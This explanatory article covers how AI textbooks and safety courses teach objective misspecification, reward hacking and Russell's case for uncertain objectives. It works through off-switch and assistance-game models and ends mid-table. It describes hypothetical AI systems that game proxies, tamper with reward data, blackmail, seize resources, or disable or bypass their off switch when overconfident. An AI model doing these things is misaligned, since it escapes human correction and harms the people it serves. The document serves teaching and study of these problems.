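# How AI textbooks and introductory safety courses teach objective misspecification

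## Objective misspecification and the teaching materials examined

Objective misspecification is a mismatch between the objective that designers give an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or train it on, and the result they want. The mismatch matters because many AI systems work by optimisation, in which a training procedure adjusts the system, or the system searches among possible actions, to make some number as high as possible. The optimisation takes no account of anything the number omits. Students of AI now meet the problem in a leading general textbook, a textbook devoted to safety, free online courses and university modules. These materials use overlapping but not identical terms, so it helps to define the terms first.

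### The basic terms

Suppose a company builds a program to teach fractions to ten-year-olds. The program chooses exercises, gives hints and plans each lesson. The company wants the pupils to understand fractions. This is the *intended objective*, whether or not anyone at the company has written it down.

Understanding is hard to measure, so the company trains the program to raise pupils' marks in an end-of-term test. The mark is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the intended objective. During training, the program tries different ways of filling lessons, and an algorithm makes it more likely to repeat whatever led to high marks. Computer scientists call this reinforcement learning, and the mark is the reward.

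A child can get good marks without understanding the subject, by memorising past papers or seeing the answers beforehand. The company therefore misspecified the objective when it chose the test, before the program had taught anybody. When the objective is a reward, the usual term is *reward misspecification*. In *TI pioneer*, an interview by the Estonian public broadcaster ERR, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell attributes the general difficulty to designers being unable to fit everything that matters into any single measure of performance.

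A misspecified objective can lead to *specification gaming*. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, a post from the AI laboratory DeepMind, define it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". One of their everyday examples is a student who copies from another to do well on a homework assignment. The tutoring program would be gaming its specification if it drilled pupils on past papers or showed them the answers. Russell, in the same interview, holds that a useful machine tutor should motivate children and adapt to how each of them learns, not simply hand out answers. Specification gaming is commonly called *reward hacking* when the objective is a reward. Both names suggest cheating, but the definition does not require an intent to cheat. The algorithm strengthens drilling because marks went up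 afterwards, and the program does not need any representation of what a test is for.

*Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Before the program arrived, a mark of 80 was fair evidence that a child understood fractions, but it is much weaker evidence after a term of lessons that an algorithm has shaped to produce marks. The company's pupils may understand less, and it can no longer rely on their marks to notice this.

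### What happens to the intended objective as the proxy rises

Let U be how well an outcome meets the intended objective and V be its score on the proxy. The designer wants high U, but the system maximises V. Much of the theory of misspecification is about what happens to U as V increases.

A small calculation shows why the answer is not obvious. Suppose that the program has ten hours with each pupil, and that a pupil with no lessons at all would score 40. An hour of proper teaching adds 3 points of understanding and 3 marks. An hour of drilling on past papers adds 5 marks and no understanding. With *t* hours of teaching and *d* hours of drilling,

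U = 3*t* and V = 40 + 3*t* + 5*d*, where *t* + *d* ≤ 10.

Suppose also that the program wastes most of its time at first, then learns to use all of it, and finds the past papers only late in training.

| Stage of training | Teaching hours | Drilling hours | U | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much time wasted | 4 | 0 | 12 | 52 |
| All time used for teaching | 10 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| Past papers come in | 5 | 5 | 15 | 80 |
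| Drilling only | 0 | 10 | 0 | 90 |

U and V both rise over the first two rows, and a company that stopped there would conclude that the test was a good proxy. After that, each hour moved from teaching to drilling adds 2 marks and lowers understanding by 3 points. V keeps rising throughout, so the company could not tell from the marks that understanding had started to fall.

The collapse depends on the numbers, however. If an hour of drilling added only 2 marks, ten hours of teaching would give the highest V as well as the highest U, and the misspecification would do no harm. If drilling added 2 points of understanding along with its 5 marks, ten hours of drilling would leave U at 20, worse than the 30 that teaching could have achieved but well above the 12 at the start. A mismatch between U and V therefore does not always lead to disaster. For V to be safe to maximise, the option with the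 highest V must also have the highest U, but the two can rank the other options differently. This condition can fail when a more capable system or a longer search adds options. For example, a program that obtained the answer key would have an option with V at 100 and U at 0.

Drawing up such a table requires a way to measure U separately. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a suite of small reinforcement learning environments that illustrate eight safety problems, including reward gaming and unwanted side effects. Each environment has a performance function that is hidden from the agent and measures compliance with the intended behaviour. The agent's reward corresponds to V, and the hidden function corresponds to U. U can be measured here because the researchers wrote both functions. The tutoring company has no such function for understanding; if it had one,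 it could have trained on that from the start. At best it can pay teachers to interview a sample of pupils, which gives a better proxy but is too slow and expensive to do after every lesson.

### Wrong objective, wrong goal learned, or poor performance

If the pupils finish the term with a weak grasp of fractions, at least three different things could have gone wrong. AI textbooks and courses often don't distinguish between them.

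The objective itself may have been wrong. The company set the program to maximise marks, and the program did so correctly, by drilling.

A program can also learn the wrong goal from a correct objective. In a variant of the example, the company replaces the test with interviews by skilled teachers, whose grades track each pupil's understanding exactly. The pupils in training all speak English at home, and the ones who understand fractions are also the ones who can explain them fluently. The program learns to aim for fluent explanation. When a school with many newly arrived immigrant children adopts it, the program spends hours coaching the phrasing of children who can already add a half and a third. This is called *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system that learned from correct feedback competently pursues a wrong goal in new situations.

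The program may also be optimizing for understanding but teaching badly. Its hints might confuse the children, and it might wrongly identify which of them are lost.

To tell these failures apart, it helps to check how the training feedback would grade the bad lessons. Drilling scores well on the end-of-term test. The interviewers would have graded the coaching in phrasing poorly, but they never saw such pupils during training. The confusing hints earned poor grades all along, so the company could have known about them. The remedies also differ. A company with a bad measure needs a better one, and a company whose program has learned the wrong goal needs more varied pupils in training. More ability would help the program that teaches badly, but it would only lead the program that maximises marks to use the past papers sooner.

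A comment in the LessWrong discussion of *Specification gaming* divides the wrong-objective case into failures to capture the task in a reward function and failures to implement that function correctly. Even a reward that captures the task perfectly can fail if it relies on false assumptions about the environment or if the agent can tamper with it. For example, the interviewers' grades might be faultless but still fail as a reward because two siblings share one account, or because the program can write to the database that holds the grades.

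Teaching exercises do not always leave room for these distinctions. The *Template Session Plan* (2024) from BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that runs free online courses, has participants teach one another real cases of misalignment. Each learner must then describe, without notes, what the designers intended and what the system actually did, and name the type of misalignment. The two options are outer misalignment, in which the training objective or feedback is wrong, and inner misalignment, in which the trained system pursues something else. Researchers dispute both labels. Comparing intended with actual behaviour is a sound habit, but the plan has no label for a system that did the right task badly, so a participant who brings such a case may well force it into one of the two types.

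### The materials

Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (2021) is a general textbook that covers topics from search and logic to robotics, and misspecification is one of its themes. The fourth edition appeared in 2020 and its current electronic version in December 2021. Pearson, the publisher, says more than 1,500 universities use the book. The speaker biography in Munk Debates' *Stuart Russell* gives the same figure and adds that the universities are in 135 countries, but neither page explains the count. The fourth edition is still the one on sale, and in the ERR interview Russell mentions a fifth only as something he and Norvig might write. He also says they put the fourth together in 2019, when GPT-2 was available but nobody was yet working on post-training, the stage in which developers make a language model helpful and teach it to refuse some requests. The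 book's treatment of objectives therefore predates the chatbots that most of its present readers use.

The introduction to *Artificial Intelligence* raises the subject in Sections 1.1.5 and 1.5, where Russell and Norvig criticise what they call the standard model, in which machines are built to optimise a fixed, fully specified objective. Long extracts from both sections are free online, but readers must buy or borrow the book for the later chapters, which contain the mathematics. "Making Simple Decisions" is Chapter 16 in the American edition and Chapter 15 in the Global Edition, which Pearson lists as Russell and Norvig (2024), so a chapter's title is a safer guide than its number.

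The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, produced *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (CRC Press, 2025), a textbook devoted entirely to safety. It is for upper-level undergraduates, postgraduates and anyone else who wants an overview of the field. It is the easiest of the materials to check because its website offers the whole book as a free download and section by section, alongside a print edition and a linked course. Two of its eight chapters bear directly on misspecification. One covers the safety of single AI systems and has sections on monitoring, robustness and alignment. The other has sections on wellbeing, preferences, happiness and social welfare functions, all candidates for what U should contain when the system's designers want to benefit society at large.

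BlueDot Impact, which describes itself as a London-based nonprofit founded in 2022, teaches free online courses in small groups. Its *Technical AI Safety* course takes 30 hours, over six days or six weeks. For each session, participants read and write for two to three hours, then join about eight others for a two-hour discussion led by an AI safety expert. BlueDot says it has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022, although its older description of itself still gives the figure as 5,000.

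BlueDot Impact's courses change quickly, so "the BlueDot course" can mean several different things. *AI Alignment (2023)* (BlueDot Impact, 2023) had one unit on reward misspecification and a separate one on goal misgeneralisation. The public page for the misspecification unit, *Unit 2*, lists eight required core readings and eight optional ones. In BlueDot Impact's current *Unit 1*, on the technical challenge of building AI safely, two of the six core readings are named for specification gaming and reward hacking. By February 2026, the organisation was running four courses, on AGI strategy, technical AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity, and none was still called AI Alignment (BlueDot Impact, 2026).

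The titles of the readings are public, but viewing the full course content requires a free BlueDot account. Jones (2024), in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, counts exercises and discussion activities as parts of the curriculum alongside the readings. Some of the discussion plans are public, including the one with the case-study exercise, which BlueDot has since replaced with a newer version. BlueDot also lets other groups adapt its reading lists, exercises, sample answers and discussion documents if they credit BlueDot and market the course under a different name.

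University reading groups are similar to this family. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), an eight-week programme from a student group at MIT, shares its name with BlueDot's earlier courses. It spends a week each on outer and inner alignment and assigns no work outside the weekly meetings. The public page for *Week 2* introduces outer alignment as the problem of getting systems to optimise for what people care about rather than for "an imperfect stand-in", which describes the gap between U and V in plain words.

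University courses taught for credit vary more. An AI safety course at Stanford (2025) has a lecture on reward functions, alignment and human preferences in the second week, directly before one on encoding human preferences in AI, and assesses students through quizzes and a final project. Princeton's *COS 598A*, on AI safety and alignment, gives half of the grade to a project by a team of two or three. Students also submit at least four written responses to papers, each summarising the paper and analysing its strengths and limitations. Public course pages like these show which topics a lecturer chose and what students hand in, though much of the explaining happens in lectures.

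## The case against fixed objectives in Russell and Norvig

In *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig credit the standard model with guiding AI research since the field began, and they think it suits tasks such as chess or finding the shortest route, where the objective comes with the task. They object to its assumption that people can give a machine a complete objective, which becomes less realistic as machines move from artificial tasks into the real world. They make this case in a few pages, mostly through examples.

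### The argument and its illustrations

Russell and Norvig start from the difficulty of writing down a real-world objective. Their example is a self-driving car that is meant to reach its destination safely. Every road carries some risk of injury, so a car with a strict goal of safety would stay in the garage. Its designers must decide how much risk to accept for a given amount of progress, how much the car may annoy other drivers, and how gently it should brake and steer. Russell and Norvig think such questions are hard to answer in advance. The example supports that claim well, but it isn't evidence of danger, because a car that stays in the garage hurts nobody and its owner will quickly notice the fault.

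Russell and Norvig next argue that a machine can do harm through whatever its objective leaves out. They return to the example of chess, which had seemed unproblematic. A program that could reason and act beyond the board might blackmail its opponent, bribe the audience to make noise while the opponent is thinking, or take over extra computing power. They stress that none of this would be irrational, because the designers made winning the sole objective. That objective is adequate for ordinary chess programs only because they can do nothing except move pieces. Russell and Norvig also use the example to argue that a wrong objective does more damage when the system is more intelligent.

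Researchers have so far dealt with wrong objectives by resetting the system, correcting the objective and trying again. Russell and Norvig hold that this stops working once people deploy capable systems in the real world. They quote the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had seen a checkers program learn to beat its creator. Wiener warned in 1960 that if we use a machine "with whose operation we cannot interfere effectively", we had better be sure that we gave it the purpose we really want. His warning does not cover machines that people can still interfere with, since they can correct a wrong purpose.

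King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and regretted it after touching his food, drink and family. Russell and Norvig call the general difficulty the King Midas problem, and note that in such stories the third wish, if there is one, is to undo the first two. The myth illustrates how leaving something out of an objective can have consequences that are hard to reverse. It does not illustrate the claim about intelligence, because nothing in the story searches for clever ways to make gold.

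Russell and Norvig conclude from these premises that the machine should pursue people's objectives while remaining uncertain what they are, instead of having a definite purpose put into it by its designers. It would then have an incentive to act cautiously, ask permission, learn from what people do and defer to human control. They define the *value alignment problem* as "achieving agreement between our true preferences and the objective we put into the machine", or in the notation used earlier, getting V to agree with U.

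### The vacuum cleaner and the design rule

This argument is new in the fourth edition, but the book has included an example of specification gaming since the first. In chapter 2 of that edition, *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig (1995) suggest judging a vacuum-cleaning agent by the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. In a footnote, they warn that a clever agent would bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up. They add that the designer really wants to measure how clean the floor is, but that this is harder than weighing dirt.

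By the third edition, the example had moved into the main text, and the agent now dumps the dirt it has collected and cleans it up again. In that edition's version of *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig also draw from it the general rule that designers should base a performance measure on "what one actually wants in the environment" rather than on how they think the agent should behave. They suggest awarding the vacuum cleaner one point for each clean square at each time step. The fourth edition keeps both the example and the rule, according to a reader's notes, *Russell Norvig Chapter 02*.

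The chapter's toy world shows how much depends on what the agent can do. It has two squares, and the agent acts for 1,000 time steps, moving left, moving right or sucking up dirt. Suppose both squares start dirty, the agent starts on the left one, and we count clean squares after every action. The last row of the table adds a dumping action, which the chapter's precise version of the problem does not include.

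| Agent | Times it cleans a dirty square | Points for clean squares |
|---|---|---|
| Cleans both squares immediately | 2 | 1,998 |
| Waits, then cleans both in the last three steps | 2 | 4 |
| Sucks up and dumps dirt on the left square throughout | 500 | 500 |

If the agent cannot dump dirt, a measure based on dirt collected gives the same score to the prompt cleaner and to one that leaves both squares dirty for 997 steps. The measure is poor, but the prompt cleaner still gets the top score. Once the agent can dump dirt, the prompt cleaner scores 2 out of a possible 500. Only the available actions have changed, as when the chess program gains the ability to act beyond the board.

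The rule is good advice, but it doesn't remove the problem. One reason designers depart from it, according to the 1995 footnote, is that what they want is often harder to measure. A measure of the environment can also leave things out. A household robot rewarded for clean floors could score well by keeping children out of the kitchen. In the third edition, Russell and Norvig mention possible penalties for electricity and noise, and point out that steady, mediocre cleaning can give the same average cleanliness as energetic cleaning with long breaks. They did not always follow the rule themselves. Five pages after the footnote, a table in the first edition gives an English tutoring program the goal of maximising the student's score on a test, the same proxy the company chose in the fractions example.

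### From the third edition to the fourth

Russell (2019) recalls in *Human Compatible* that the first edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook ended with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?", which reached no firm conclusions. By the third edition in 2010, he writes, many people were considering whether superhuman AI might be a bad thing, but most were outside mainstream AI research. By 2013, he was convinced that the issue belonged in the mainstream.

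The third edition reflects that position. *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook*, a 2011 forum post, finds one sentence on the concern in chapter 1 and three and a half pages in chapter 26. Much of the longer passage reports other people's views. MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces parts of it, including the suggestion that even an innocuous chess program could endanger society. Russell and Norvig credit this idea to the researcher Stephen Omohundro in the third edition, but make the point about chess themselves in the first chapter of the fourth.

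In the third edition, Russell and Norvig surveyed other people's views but also wrote in their own voice that it is "not so easy" to specify the right utility function, a numerical measure of how good each outcome is. They imagined a system told to minimise human suffering. Since people find ways to suffer even in paradise, its best plan would be to end the human race as soon as possible.

The bigger change is in which risk Russell and Norvig emphasise. The third edition listed three sources of risk: a wrong utility function, a mistaken estimate of the state of the world (as when a missile defence system detects an attack that is not happening), and learning that could turn a system into something with unintended behaviour. They called the last the most serious. In the fourth edition's opening argument, a wrong objective is the main danger, and learning is chiefly part of the remedy, because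 the machine is meant to learn what people prefer.

The third edition contained a separate objection to fixed objectives, in a passage on Eliezer Yudkowsky's work. People's values change, so a powerful agent built in 1800 with the morals of the time would now be fighting to restore slavery. An objective that was complete when its designers wrote it could therefore become wrong later. A commenter on the 2011 post doubted that parts of the passage represented Yudkowsky's position, and suspected that Russell and Norvig had either misread him or quietly disagreed.

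The treatment of driving changed in a similar way. In the third edition's second chapter, an automated taxi should be safe, fast, legal, comfortable and profitable. Russell and Norvig note that some of these goals conflict, "so tradeoffs will be required", and present the trade-offs as part of the designer's job. The fourth edition's introduction uses much the same trade-offs as evidence that the designer cannot do this job completely.

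### Does an incomplete objective have to do harm?

Russell and Norvig write that a system deployed with an incorrect objective "will have negative consequences". This does not follow just because an objective is incomplete. A navigation program that minimises driving time ignores the scenery, but the worst result is a dull drive. As the tutoring example showed, an omission does serious damage only if the highest-scoring option sacrifices something important the objective left out.

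In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) accepts a version of this point. He describes the standard model as an extreme special case of his own approach, one that applies when it is reasonable to suppose that people can completely specify the relevant objectives within the machine's scope of action. A chess engine's objective can therefore ignore blackmail, but a general-purpose assistant with access to email has a much wider scope, so its objective must cover more.

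Russell has made claims of varying strength about how likely harm is when the scope is wide. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), he wrote that success with AI in its current form "could well be catastrophic". In *If We Succeed*, he calls a future in which misaligned machines take control "almost inevitable" under the standard model. The same essay also makes a more careful claim, that deploying machines with fixed objectives is irrational when there is a significant possibility that those objectives diverge from our own. This claim is easier to defend because it does not require every incomplete objective to do harm. But it makes the case for abandoning fixed objectives depend on how likely and how bad the divergence would be in each application, and the textbook's opening argument offers no way to estimate either.

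The claim that intelligence makes matters worse needs a similar qualification. It is most plausible for systems that gain more ways to act as they become more intelligent. A chess engine can become far stronger and still only choose moves. In the tutoring example, greater ability helped the pupils until the program found the past papers.

As for resetting, there is some evidence that people can tolerate a deployed system whose objective is faulty. In Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), the roboticist Dorsa Sadigh describes getting stuck in San Francisco behind a self-driving car that had stalled in the street. Its programmers had told it to avoid moving objects, and it was avoiding something like a plastic bag blowing in the wind. The car's objective was incomplete, but the result was a nuisance that engineers could presumably fix with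 an update.

Trying again helps much less when the damage is permanent, when nobody notices it, or when the machine resists correction. Russell relies on the last of these in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. He expects a sufficiently capable machine to acquire resources and defend itself against interference, because being stopped would prevent it from achieving its objective.

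Russell also gives an example of lasting damage that is supposedly already happening. Social media companies use algorithms that maximise clicks, and he argues that these learn to change users' preferences so that their clicks become easier to predict. The users would stay changed even if the company replaced its algorithm. If Russell is right, this is a better example than the car or the chess program, because it involves simple software, a familiar proxy and large-scale harm. But his evidence is thin. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the source he cites for the manipulation is a *Wired* article that he co-wrote, and he says only that the effect "may be contributing" to polarisation. In *Human Compatible*, he goes further and includes the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

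### Objectives that a system learns

Russell and Norvig write about objectives that people put into machines, but developers of many current systems use training to produce the behaviour they want rather than writing it out. Russell says this still falls within the standard model. In *If We Succeed*, he counts reinforcement learning as an instance of that model because someone gives the system a reward function and it learns whatever behaviour maximises the reward.

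One can extend that reply to rewards learned from human judgements. Once developers stop updating such a reward, the system trains against a fixed function, which may be wrong wherever the judgements were mistaken or missing. The problem is arguably harder to spot than with a written objective, since there is no list of goals to check for omissions.

The reply does not cover a system that learns a goal different from its reward. The first edition had already noted that an agent need not contain any representation of its goals, and that the goals may simply describe the measure by which people judge its design. So choosing the right measure does not determine what a trained agent will pursue. The fourth edition defines value alignment only in terms of the objective that people put into the system. Russell likewise attributes the danger to fixed objectives "that we ourselves have inserted",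 and sees no need to suppose that machines generate their own.

In a discussion of *Artificial Intelligence* on the online forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that making a machine uncertain about its objective does not address inner misalignment or solve any major problem of outer misalignment. Another defended Russell's idea, arguing that an uncertain machine would defer to people when it might be about to do something bad, but agreed that the idea did not seem to help with inner misalignment.

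The critics seem to be right about inner misalignment. If training can give a system the wrong goal, it can also fail to give it the uncertainty that its designers intended. The broader charge about outer misalignment is harder to assess because the commenter did not explain it, saying that would take more writing.

### Is uncertainty enough?

Even if all the premises hold, uncertainty alone does not make a machine cautious. Suppose a car's software considers it equally likely that its passenger wants speed or a smooth ride. If it can never find out which, it does best by maximising the average of the two objectives, so it will drive exactly like a car with that average as its fixed objective. It has a reason to ask the passenger only if an answer could change how it drives.

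Russell himself writes in *If We Succeed* that the main difference between his model and the standard one is that, in his, information about preferences flows from people to the machine while it is running. The textbook's introduction alludes to this when it mentions learning through observation, but a reader could easily take the machine's uncertainty about preferences to be the safeguard in itself.

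The machine must also interpret human behaviour correctly. Russell gives the example of a machine that watches someone lose at chess. If it assumes people always act rationally, it may conclude from the losing move that the player wanted to lose. A wrong assumption about how behaviour reveals preferences can therefore bring back the original problem by making the machine confident in a mistaken objective. Russell and Norvig acknowledge this difficulty in the introduction and leave the details to chapter 27.

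Learning human preferences also raises the question of whose preferences count. In the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, which is not about the textbook, Hibbard worries less about an AI that cannot learn human values than about one that accurately knows the values of its "wealthy and powerful human masters" and dominates everyone else for their benefit. Such a machine could satisfy the textbook's definition of value alignment if "our true preferences" meant its owners' preferences. Russell and Norvig recognise that people may not have consistent preferences as a group, and Russell lists decisions that affect several people among the open problems.

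### The standard model in the rest of the book

After arguing against the standard model, Russell and Norvig admit that almost all the technical material in the fourth edition still reflects it, because almost all AI research has taken place within that framework, a fact they call "perhaps unfortunate". The exceptions they list include a result about when a machine will allow people to switch it off, the study of assistance games, and methods for inferring preferences from behaviour.

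Chapter 2 still defines a rational agent as one that selects the actions it expects to maximise its performance measure. In the book's online exercises, *Artificial Intelligence AIMA Exercises*, students show that a simple vacuum-cleaning agent is rational under stated assumptions, then describe a rational agent that loses a point for each movement. Both tasks provide the performance measure, and students work out the behaviour that suits it.

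Some lecturers teach the choice of measure. Slides from the University of Minnesota use the dirt-dumping agent to explain why a measure should refer to the environment. Drake University's *CS143* compares dirt collected with clean squares and teaches the same design rule, but introduces both as examples of a "fixed performance measure". Students can learn this material well and become better at choosing a fixed objective without considering chapter 1's argument against fixed objectives.

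## The mathematics of uncertain objectives in Russell and Norvig

Russell and Norvig use a few small models in chapters 16, 18 and 22 to argue that machines should be uncertain about their objectives. Most of the models can be solved by hand, which makes it easy to see what each conclusion depends on.

### The off-switch game

In chapter 16, a robot called Robbie is arranging a trip for a woman called Harriet and has found an expensive hotel room. Its objective is to do what is best for her, but it is uncertain how much she would like the room. Robbie can book the room immediately, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for Harriet to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The model comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), where acting immediately stands for anything that bypasses human oversight, such as disabling the switch.

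Suppose that the room's value to Harriet could be anything from −40 to +60, with every value equally likely. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, credits this example to Russell's *Human Compatible*. Booking the room is worth +10 on average, the midpoint of the range, and switching off is worth 0. If Robbie waits, there is a 60% chance that Harriet likes the room, in which case it is worth 30 to her on average. Otherwise she switches him off and gets 0. Waiting is therefore worth

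0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18.

The advantage over booking is 8, which equals the expected loss that Harriet prevents, because there is a 40% chance that the room's value is negative, and its average value in that case is −20.

The same reasoning works for any belief. If P(*u*) is the probability density that Robbie gives to the value *u*, then

value of booking = ∫ *u* P(*u*) d*u* over all *u*,

value of waiting = ∫ *u* P(*u*) d*u* over positive *u* only.

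Waiting replaces every negative value with zero, so it is never worse than acting immediately. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard theorem of decision theory, that free information never lowers the expected utility of someone who uses it rationally. Here, the free information is what Robbie learns from Harriet's answer, which is whether *u* is positive.

The advantage shrinks as Robbie becomes more certain. In the table, the average stays at +10 and only the width of the range changes.

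| Robbie's belief about the room's value | Booking | Waiting | Advantage of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to +60 | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| −20 to +40 | 10 | 13.3 | 3.3 |
| −10 to +30 | 10 | 11.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 to +20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| exactly +10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

In the last two rows, Robbie expects Harriet to agree whatever happens, so he gains nothing by asking her. If asking has any downside, such as the risk of losing the room, he will book it without her.

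In the introduction to *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig summarise the result as saying that a machine gains from leaving its off switch working "if and only if it is uncertain about the human objective". Both directions of this claim are too strong. In the fourth row, Robbie is uncertain how much Harriet will like the room, but he has no reason to ask because he is sure she won't dislike it. The uncertainty has to be about whether the action is good or bad. Conversely, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out in a footnote that a machine that knows a person's preferences perfectly may still need to be stopped because it lacks some fact about the world. Robbie might know exactly what Harriet likes in a hotel but not know that she has cancelled the trip. Designers could also reward a machine for being switched off, though this creates other problems.

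### A human who makes mistakes

So far Harriet has always chosen correctly. Suppose instead that she gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, however much is at stake. When she is right, waiting is worth 18 on average. When she is wrong, she rejects all the good rooms and accepts all the bad ones, which is worth −8. The value of waiting is therefore

18(1 − *e*) − 8*e* = 18 − 26*e*.

The expected payoff from deferring exceeds 10 as long as Harriet's error rate *e* is below 4/13, so Robbie should defer to her even if she is wrong 30% of the time. If he believes that the room's value lies between −10 and +30, he should defer only if she errs less than 10% of the time. If he is certain that the room is worth +10, he should ignore her if she has any chance of erring.

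Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a model in which mistakes do less harm, because people make most of them when little is at stake. Harriet accepts a room worth *u* with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*u*/β)), where a larger β means more random choices. With β at 10, she accepts a room worth +10 about 73% of the time and one worth +40 about 98% of the time. Under Robbie's original belief, she chooses wrongly in almost 14% of cases, but waiting is still worth about 16.5 because most of those mistakes involve rooms whose value to her is close to zero.

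They also derive a general formula for the case in which Robbie's belief is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

advantage of waiting = σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × Pr(correction).

The slope is how fast Harriet's probability of agreeing rises as the action becomes better for her. A correction is any case in which she overrules Robbie's best guess. The first term is the gain from her interventions tracking her interests, and the second is the loss they would cause if they were random. If her decisions don't depend on *u*, the slope is zero and Robbie can learn nothing from them.

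Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a machine should sometimes refuse to defer. They give the example of an autonomous car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not offer its passenger a big red off switch. The example is persuasive because we know the car is right and the toddler isn't. But in their formula, whether the machine defers depends on its own estimates of its reliability and the human's, so an overconfident machine could also refuse to defer to a competent adult.

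*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where the human sends a message about their preferences and the robot estimates their utilities from it. If the human is fully rational, the robot never disables its switch. If the human is boundedly rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty is not enough by itself. In the calculation with *e*, Robbie is just as uncertain when Harriet errs 40% of the time, but he no longer waits.

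### A machine that learns enough to stop deferring

As Robbie learns more about Harriet, his range of possible values should narrow, and he moves down the table. The better he thinks he knows her, the less he gains by asking and the fewer mistakes he will tolerate from her.

Robbie may also have a reason to bypass Harriet before he has learned anything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note as a limitation that the human's decision is the only source of information in their game. With other sources available, a robot might disable its off switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. Suppose Robbie could learn each room's exact value to Harriet from her old hotel reviews. He would then book only good rooms and achieve the full 18 without her. If she errs 10% of the time, waiting for her is worth 15.4, so he does better by bypassing her.

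Within the model, Robbie does no harm by ignoring Harriet. His prior and his updating are accurate, so by the time he ignores her, he knows what she wants and does it more reliably than she would. But people want an off switch mainly for cases in which something has gone wrong with the machine, and in those cases its beliefs may be inaccurate.

### A prior that excludes the true preferences

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can make an AI system misjudge a risky option. The system chooses between a safe option, worth 1 to a person, and a risky one, worth 2 − 52θ. The number θ represents her preferences and is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky option is worth either 2 or −50. The system is not given the value of θ, but it can learn about it from her instructions. In one system out of ten, however, a programmer has typed a plus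 sign instead of the minus, so the system calculates that the risky option is worth either 2 or 54.

This system is still uncertain about what the person wants, but it takes the risky option because that option looks better under both preferences it considers possible. It does so even if the person tells it to choose the safe option or shut down. A faulty system and θ = 1 occur together 5% of the time, which lowers the expected payoff by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the game is not worth playing whatever the person does.

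A wrong prior can have the same effect without any error in the code. If Robbie gives zero probability to Harriet disliking a hotel, her objection cannot raise that probability. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the strength of the evidence, so the result is still zero. He will have to conclude that she pressed the switch by mistake.

One remedy is to start with a prior broad enough to include the truth. Russell acknowledges in *If We Succeed* that a robot solving an assistance game has non-negative value to people only under assumptions about the "support and bias" of its prior, meaning which preferences it considers possible and how accurately it weighs them. Carey doubts that designers can meet this standard, because exact reasoning over all possible worlds and value functions is intractable, and approximations can contain mistakes. Designers could instead make the robot less certain,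 but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that exaggerated uncertainty makes it less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose between.

Carey's alternative is a small, verified module that shuts the system down on command, whatever the rest of the system calculates. Suppose that, in his example, the risky option passes through a state in which the person can issue the command. The person recommends the safe option and orders a shutdown if the system ends up in that state. A working system then earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9. But a faulty system that can find a route around that state will take it, and the expected loss returns. Rewarding the system heavily for shutting down doesn't help, since working systems then shut down too and nobody benefits. Carey still thinks it is feasible to describe, within the assistance framework, a system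 with no incentive to remove such a module.

Neth identifies two further assumptions behind the original result that might fail. An AI agent might not value learning in the way the theorem requires, and even if it does, it might not be certain to learn our actual preferences. Carey's faulty system is a clear example of the second problem.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the wish to switch a machine off as something a person communicates alongside their other preferences. The robot can block or cause its own shutdown, and one requirement is that preferences about outcomes and about shutdown should not depend on each other. In the hotel example, by contrast, Harriet presses the switch only because she dislikes the room. In practice, people may want to turn a machine off for reasons unrelated to its current plan, and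 its designers would want it to comply then too.

### The paperclip game

In the off-switch game, Harriet gives a single yes-or-no answer. Chapter 18 covers assistance games more generally, using an example from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), whose title was the framework's original name. Harriet needs paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. She knows θ, while Robbie considers every value equally likely. Harriet acts first and makes two paperclips, one of each, or two staples. Robbie sees what she made, then makes 90 paperclips, 50 of each, or 90 staples. Both try to maximise the total value to Harriet.

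Suppose first that she ignores Robbie and makes whatever is worth most to her. She makes two paperclips if θ is above 0.5 and two staples if it is below, and is willing to make one of each only if it is exactly 0.5. If Robbie sees two staples, he infers that θ is between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25. His best response is to make 90 staples, which are worth 67.5 on average, against 50 for the mixed batch. If he sees two paperclips, he makes 90 paperclips, and if he sees one of each, he makes 50 of each.

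Harriet can now do better by taking his response into account. Her three choices lead to these totals:

| Harriet makes | Robbie makes | Total value to Harriet |
|---|---|---|
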